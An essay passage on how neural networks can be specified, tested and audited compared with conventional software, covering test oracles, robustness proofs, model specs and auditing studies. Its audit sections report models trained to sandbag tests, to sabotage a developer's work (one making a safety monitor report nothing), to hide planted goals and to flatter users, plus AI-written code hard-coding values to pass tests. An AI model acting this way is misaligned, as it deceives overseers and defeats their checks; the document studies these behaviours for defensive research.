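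The method has no contracts to check inside the network, because nobody specified what each layer should do. Training adjusts all the layers together, and each layer adapts to what the earlier ones supply. Researchers can write a contract for a layer after studying it, but the network may not satisfy it on other inputs, and retraining may change what the layer does.

### How a tester knows that an answer is wrong

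Even without contracts, a tester can run a system and look for wrong answers, but has to be able to recognise them. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an answer is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define it as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observed responses. They compare it with an ideal "ground truth" oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Real oracles usually lack at least one of these properties, and many can't judge some cases at all.

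The oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a good way to tell whether a program's output is correct, is older than modern machine learning. Some programs, such as simulations of next week's weather, are written because nobody knows the answer, so a tester can't look up what they should have produced.

Testers therefore use partial oracles, which catch some wrong answers without defining the right one. This is a reply to the first premise, since it shows that engineers can do useful checking with much less than a full specification. Similarly, according to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a tester only needs to know whether a given test should have passed on a given version, although two engineers may disagree even about that.

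| Partial oracle | In a conventional program | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | A crash is nearly always a fault. | A pass through the network rarely crashes. The nearest equivalents, such as numerical overflow or endlessly repeated text, cover few of the failures that matter. |
| Memory safety | Writing past the end of a block of memory is a fault, whatever the program is for. | The weights have no equivalent, though the code that runs them does. |
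| Comparison with an earlier version | An unexpected change in an old test's result suggests a new fault. | Testers can do this too, but retraining changes many answers, and most of the changes may be harmless. |
| Comparison with an independent version | Two programs for the same task should agree. | Testers can compare two models, but models trained on similar data may share mistakes. |
| Relations between outputs | Multiplying a program's results for eᵃ and e⁻ᵃ should give 1. | Testers can use many such relations. A photograph and its mirror image should usually get the same label, for example. |

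Many of the security flaws that AI systems have recently found in old software involve crashes or memory errors. Neural networks have almost no comparable faults. An AI system that searched a language model for faults as thoroughly would still need a way to tell which strange answers were wrong.

Relations between outputs, known as metamorphic relations, carry over to networks much better. Barr and colleagues give examples from search engines, where nobody knows the right list of results. A search for "cats" shouldn't return more pages than a search for "cats or dogs". A tester of a medical chatbot could ask the same question in English and in French and check that the recommended doses agree. If the doses differ, at least one is wrong, though both may be wrong even if they agree.

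When no other oracle is available, testers rely on people. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) cites an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle for a machine-learning system, and notes that companies often pay outside firms to label examples by hand. Testers also increasingly use language models. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies that used language models to help decide whether conventional software was behaving correctly. Just over half of the systems did so without any specification.

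Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one could point to if someone challenged the verdict. Suppose a function for recognising leap years wrongly accepts 1900, which wasn't a leap year because years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. If a language model derives its test from the existing code, the test may require the function to accept 1900, and it will then fail if someone fixes the bug. A test derived from the written rule will catch the bug. A model may also catch it from memory, but then there is no document to point to. Chatbot answers often have no written rule behind them, so a judge is probably relying on its own knowledge or on criteria that somebody made up for the test.

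### Why most proofs concern robustness

The oracle problem explains why people who verify networks so often choose to prove robustness. In the notation of Cordeiro and colleagues, a network f is robust around an input x̂ if

for every x, |x − x̂| ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that somebody has to choose. This is a metamorphic relation, since it compares two outputs without stating what either should be. Of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 competition, 11 mainly test robustness, and these account for about two thirds of the cases in the main track.

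A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, so robustness is useful only alongside separate evidence of accuracy. The proofs also cover very small regions. One benchmark simulates a robot's camera moving by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Ideally, a requirement would cover every picture the network could receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Verifiers therefore check small regions around existing pictures.

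Relations over wider regions are becoming easier to state. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could describe only one use of one network. The new version can relate several uses of a network, or several networks. The organisers also added 50 cases that test whether collision-avoidance networks respond to changes in a consistent direction. These cases go beyond robustness, but somebody still has to decide which direction is right.

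### A network with a real specification

People could make such decisions for the ACAS Xu networks because they had designed the system before anyone trained a network. *Reluplex* (2017) describes how developers of this collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft first built a table of advice for different situations, using a method that weighed the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it in under 3 megabytes. The earlier design gave the networks a purpose, an example of correct advice for each entry in the table, and inputs that mean something to a pilot.

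The Reluplex paper lists ten requirements, one more than Cordeiro and colleagues count. Even here, the formal version is much narrower than the English one. The rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for example, formally applies only if

- the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
- it is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and
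- the two aircraft are travelling at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second.

The verifier proved this for all 42 networks the requirement applied to. The proof doesn't cover an aircraft 1,000 feet away, though anyone who read only the English sentence would assume it did.

Two of the violations show why it matters to know what was intended. One requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks listed in the results. These were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which can lead them to rate a turn higher even when the other aircraft is far away. Another requirement was that, if the aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice had been "weak left", the network had to repeat it or advise "clear of conflict".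 The verifier found an input on which the network did neither and its output differed from the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and in this case the plan was to retrain the network.

In each case the verifier reported an input that broke a rule. Whether to change the network or forgive the violation depended on what people wanted the system to do, and the weights couldn't have told them. (The annual competition still includes the forgiven requirement, on all 45 networks.)

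### Much software has no specification either

The most obvious reply to the objection is that most programmers also lack an up-to-date specification. This reply accepts the objection's premises but denies that they distinguish neural networks from conventional software. Barr and colleagues write that practitioners often don't write specifications, and that the ones they do write quickly go out of date. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. He thinks that for most systems, proving the code correct has cost more than the bugs would.

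This reply is right about complete, formal specifications, but a reader could find the bug in minutesLeft without one. Programmers record intent in thousands of small pieces, such as names, types, tests and messages, and each can help someone find an error near it. Some will be false, like the comment in OpenBSD that hid a flaw for 27 years, but even a false comment is a precise claim that somebody can check against the code.

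Software may be losing some of this advantage as AI writes more of it. De Moura describes programmers who accept an AI system's changes without reading them. The names and comments in such code may be clear, but the purpose they describe came from a language model, and perhaps nobody asked for it. He also discusses a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built in two weeks with a team of AI agents. According to de Moura, it contains fixed values that satisfy its test suite but won't work more generally. A reader can at least see that a function that should calculate something returns a fixed value instead. A network that had memorised its test answers would show no such mismatch, because its weights have no names or comments describing what they should do.

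### Specifications for whole models

Another reply is to accept the argument but point out that the makers of a language model can still describe in a document how they want it to behave, even if they can't say what each part is for. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024. It sets out whose instructions take priority when those of the company, the developer of an app and the user conflict, and it gives rules and worked examples. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in 2026, relies more on explaining values and reasons, but includes a short list of things the model must never do.

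These documents help testers, who can cite a passage when they call an answer wrong. But they are written in ordinary language, and their principles can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts automatically. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Doing what the user asks conflicts with being honest about the uncertainty.

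Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models and scored how far each answer favoured one value over the other. They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three language models judging by majority vote. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models tested. All five models fell short of the spec on 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1 percent of requests where the five disagreed strongly with one another.

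This second group is informative because the five models had tried quite different answers. If all of them break a rule, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, and Zhang and colleagues did find direct contradictions when they read such cases. But the models could also share a weakness, or the judges could be too strict. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, partly because they understood the same wording differently. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7 percent by majority vote and on 49.4 percent if one judge's objection was enough. When the results depend this much on who reads the specification, it can't support a precise claim about how often a model complies.

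*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to look for contradictions in model specifications. *BMMS* (2026) turned two companies' published specifications into testable obligations. It tested each set on models from the company that wrote the specification, a competitor's models and unrelated models. Two Claude models failed 0 and 9.1 percent of the obligations from Anthropic's document. But after adjusting for the difficulty of each document, the study found no clear sign that models followed their own maker's rules better than another company's. Good compliance may therefore reflect habits that most well-trained models share rather than a particular document.

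Specifications of this kind also apply only to the whole model. If Claude breaks a rule about honesty, we can tell from the constitution that the answer was wrong, but not which part of the network to repair. An engineer would have the same problem with a requirements document for a large program whose functions had no names, types or comments.

### Inferring what the makers wanted

Some tools are built to infer a specification from a system's behaviour, which challenges the premise that behaviour can't determine what a system should do. Daikon, one of the best known, starts with a long list of possible rules, such as "the result is never negative", and runs a program many times. It deletes each rule that any run breaks and reports the rest as probable rules of the program.

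If a programmer ran a tool like this on the faulty minutesLeft, it could report that the result is never negative, which is correct and intended. It could also report that the result is 0 whenever the ticket is still valid, which is true of the code but the opposite of what was intended. Somebody has to reject the rules that describe a bug or just happen to fit the test runs. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon inferred from a set of Java programs.

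Inference works better if we assume a system is right most of the time. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for places where code departs from its usual pattern. If a program checks for an error after 99 calls to a function but not after the hundredth, the omission is probably a mistake. A tester could apply the same reasoning to a language model that refuses 99 versions of a dangerous request and answers one. The model's activations might help by showing whether it represents that request differently from the others.

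The assumption that most behaviour is right is often reasonable, but it comes from outside the system, so the premise still holds. A tool that relies on this assumption can't detect a mistake that the system makes every time. If a model always flattered its users, the tool would report flattery as part of the specification.

### Training networks to have readable parts

Developers could try designing some of a neural network's parts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their networks graded arthritis from knee X-rays. It first predicted named features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then based its grade only on those predictions. A radiologist can compare each predicted feature with the X-ray, correct it and see how the grade changes. The named features work much like a contract between two halves of the network, because someone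 can check the first half without the second.

But a network can meet this contract while also passing other information through the features. If the predicted probability of a bone spur is 0.61 for one patient and 0.63 for another, both mean "probably", but the second half of the network may have learned to use the difference. Later work confirmed that such leakage happens. Restricting each feature to yes or no reduces it but can make the network less accurate. Developers also need a list of the relevant concepts and examples labelled with them, which nobody has for everything a chatbot does.

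A different method makes the parts fewer and simpler without anyone choosing what they do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI describe training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and a later attention head copied the answer to the end. The circuits for such tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But the sparse models needed at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they cannot yet replace the largest models.

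Sparse weights make it easier to find out what a network does, whereas a concept bottleneck builds in some of what its makers intended. An investigator reading the quotation-mark circuit can tell that it is correct only because everyone already knows how quotation marks should work. Even with a clear diagram of a circuit that determines when to trust a user, people would disagree about whether it was correct.

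### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues accept that safety requires a specification and propose to write one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they call for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world,
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

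The resulting guarantee has the form "if the world behaves as the model describes, the system violates the specification with probability at most p". For the insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that blood sugar must not fall to a dangerous level. This specification is much closer to what the patient cares about than a limit on the daily dose, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the parts of the network are for.

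The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model assumes that the patient eats lunch and one day the patient skips it, the proof remains valid but no longer applies. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and can give only approximate assurances about the physical world. To prove that a machine for making DNA can never produce anything dangerous, for example, one would need to predict what any sequence would do inside a human body. Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most are also the hardest to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

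Supporters can reply that a useful bound doesn't require a perfect model. Engineers design bridges with approximate physics and add a margin for error, and a pump could switch to a simpler controller when its readings stop matching the model. This reply is good where people know roughly how large the errors are, as they do for steel, but much weaker for an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody knows how wrong a model of their reactions might be.

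Since 2024, AI has made much faster progress on proofs, which help with the verifier, than anyone has shown on the other two components. Kleppmann suggests that AI could also help people write specifications by translating between formal and ordinary language. De Moura notes that specifications for systems such as voting systems and medical devices involve values as well as logic, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. Doctors can agree on how low an insulin pump may let blood sugar fall, but people disagree about what the equivalent limits should be for a general-purpose assistant. Writing those limits in a formal language would make the disagreement more precise without resolving it.

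## What audits and investigations have found

An engineer looking for a fault in a network can use all of these advantages together, and the best evidence of how much they help comes from actual attempts to find faults. In most of the controlled trials, one team trains a fault into a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

### Finding a planted fault

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden aim: to please the reward model, the automated system that scores answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped teams find it.

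People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the model's hidden aim. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play it repeatedly, with tools for chatting with the model, inspecting its features and searching its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on an early guess, but pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. The feature tools and the data search were key to its success. This is some of the best evidence that access to a network's internals and training record can help, but Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent. Searching the data may also have been unusually easy, because text written to plant a fault tends to describe it.

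*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, set by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Auditors had to classify five models, two of which "sandbagged", meaning that they deliberately did worse on some tests than they could have. A password in the prompt restored the sandbaggers' full ability, so the team that made them could prove it was still there. The auditors had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models or use gradients. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models, whereas calling every model harmless would have been right for three.

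Reading transcripts failed to expose the sandbaggers, models that deliberately underperform, because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. Probes for deception did better and correctly identified one sandbagger on many tests. But the opposing team had taught some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which also triggered the probes in harmless models.

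The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. This result fits Pope's view that gradients let developers change a model without understanding it, since a developer could use such training to remove sandbagging from all five models without knowing which ones had it.

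In an audit at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher then studied the results and correctly identified all five within two hours. In one conversation, a saboteur's fix for a crashing safety monitor was to make its detection functions return empty lists, so they would report nothing.

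The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the damning conversations individually, but they were lost among thousands of others in its summaries. The researcher found these conversations by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of this required looking at activations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

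### What internal access added

To find out how much access to a model's internals helps, researchers have to compare it with questioning the model well. The comparison also matters in practice because, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally can't see the weights of unreleased models.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

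| What the agent could do besides chatting | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

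The best tools needed no access to activations, although some needed more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Pushing activations towards honesty made the results worse because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. One such model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Chatting alone exposed this in one run out of 16, sparse autoencoder features exposed it in eight, and two of the tools that used a helper model exposed it in 15. On models with stronger training against confessing, internal tools did slightly worse on average than chatting alone.

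Some of these failures were the agent's fault. In one case, the features clearly concerned the input and output formats of programming competitions, which should have suggested that the model was writing code to pass specific tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so an agent running on a stronger model might get more from the same tools.

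Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues' *Pando* (2026) removed much of the agent's discretion. The study trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to break a safety policy based on up to four of ten facts, such as whether anyone was logging its actions. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool for inspecting the model's internals, and had to predict the other 90.

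When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradients raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, a real but small gain for a problem with only ten facts to consider. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of internal tool gave no reliable benefit. The gradients showed which facts would change the decision, while the other tools mostly showed which facts were in the prompt, which the investigator could already read.

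### What a planted fault cannot show

In each of these trials, somebody already knew the right answer. This lets researchers measure success, but it removes the problem of deciding whether a strange behaviour is a fault. The auditors also knew there was probably something to find.

That knowledge makes an accusation look more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose an auditor flags 90 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If three models in five are faulty, as in the sabotage audit, 93 percent of the flagged models are faulty. If only one in 100 is faulty, the figure drops to about 8 percent, even though the auditor's error rates are the same.

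How easily an audit finds a fault also depends on how the fault got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others, and how the training methods ranked depended on the quirk, the tool and the type of model.

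One of the seven methods put the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how an accidental fault would arise, and it often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks that a model learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still to find. Earlier successes with internal tools may therefore be due in good part to how crudely researchers planted the faults.

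Planting can also bias a test against internal tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training often damages a model's other abilities. When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, the models that recovered the most general ability also tended to be the ones in which a tool called the logit lens became most useful. (The logit lens translates a layer's activations into the words they most favour.)

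They then gave medical models one of three biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tried helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one of them, again a push towards honesty, made an age bias harder to find. Models that had kept more of their original ability revealed more about the racial bias but less about a gender bias. Because these effects run in both directions, there is no simple way to correct the audit scores for how the faults were planted.

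### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic researchers have also tested internal tools on odd behaviours that arose on their own. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system search transcripts for unexpected behaviour and try to explain it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The system tested each edit by generating 30 new answers and counting how many still showed the behaviour.

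These experiments gave the researchers a known correct answer without anyone having planted a fault. The researchers then showed other agents a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Agents that could also use one of three tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the suspicious feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

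The researchers caution that most of these behaviours were simple. Internal tools may be more useful for judging whether a model knew it was deceiving someone, which editing prompts cannot settle. But in this study, the evidence about causes came from rerunning the model with edited prompts, which took little compute. Anyone who could send prompts to the model could have done the same experiments without access to its weights.

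### Two odd habits in released models

In real investigations, investigators start without a known answer to check their findings against, and often without a clear question. In the four cases below, people first noticed that something was wrong during ordinary use of the system.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests had looked good and the people in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results. No test before release measured flattery, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

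User feedback and monitoring made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this quickly because it had saved the old weights, just as a developer can restore conventional software from a saved copy.

The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model too eager to please. One rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. This explanation is plausible, but the account describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without one of the changes, although the company had the training record it needed to do so.

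OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. The check found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. This didn't seem alarming, and the company investigated further only when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more.

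OpenAI then narrowed the search by counting mentions of goblins. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many on average as other responses. OpenAI next compared training answers that mentioned creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures.

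OpenAI investigated the habit using statistical analysis and the training record, and mentions no inspection of activations. The comparison shows directly that the reward favoured goblins, but it doesn't by itself explain why they also appeared without the Nerdy personality. Mentions had risen at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy instructions as in those with them, and later training data contained many goblin mentions written by the models themselves. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the others. That conclusion is well supported, but training a copy of the model without the reward and checking whether the goblins went away would be a firmer test.

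The explanation appeared on 29 April 2026, about five months after the first check. By then OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training too early for these changes to affect it, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress its mentions of goblins. The investigation was unusually easy in one respect, because a computer can count the word "goblin". Investigators could not search for a word to find out whether a model gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients.

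### Faults in the software around a model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the conventional software that ran the models, not to the networks themselves.

From 5 August, the software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how the company distributed work then raised the figure to 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude picks each token from a list of the most probable ones, and this fault sometimes made that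 list completely wrong.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and fixed or withdrew the faulty code between 2 and 12 September, although the routing fix took until 18 September to reach every cloud service. Its usual tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped, and different users saw different symptoms.

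The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, the operations that ran before or after it, and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround for a related rounding problem had hidden the fault since December 2024. The engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. They eventually isolated the fault in a short piece of code that failed on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

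That established the cause beyond reasonable doubt for one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. For Claude Opus 3, the evidence was user complaints consistent with the same fault. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there anyway. The engineers had an exact definition of correct behaviour, an advantage that the people investigating GPT-4o lacked. A list of the most probable tokens has to include the most probable one, regardless of how anyone judges the answer.

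### The backdoor in xz

The backdoor in the compression tool xz shows that software investigators can expose tampering even when someone is trying to hide it. The two tampered versions came out in late February and on 9 March 2024, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). Andres Freund, a programmer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, exposed them on 29 March.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that remote logins to some test systems used too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool also reported errors. Freund found that the backdoor switched itself off under certain conditions, such as when a particular setting was present, so he could record the path of execution with it active and with it inactive. The point where the two paths separated led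 him to the hostile code. Zeller had used the same strategy on the GCC compiler, comparing two nearly identical runs.

The code replaced a function that checks the cryptographic keys people use to log in. Freund had not yet worked out exactly what the code looked for, but the comparison had already shown that it caused the delay and interfered with logins. Names and stated purposes provided more evidence. Most of the hostile code was in two files labelled as test data, but no test in the first tampered version used them. A compression library also has no reason to replace a function that checks keys. Groups of weights in a network have no such labels or stated purposes.

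A backdoor in a network would also differ in two ways from the one Freund found in xz. The xz code appeared to detect rr, the record-and-replay tool, and behaved differently under it. A network can't detect that someone is copying its activations, because copying them doesn't affect the calculation. On the other hand, the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor came from the extra work its code did. A backdoor in the weights of an ordinary network wouldn't cause such a delay, since every pass takes the same amount of arithmetic.
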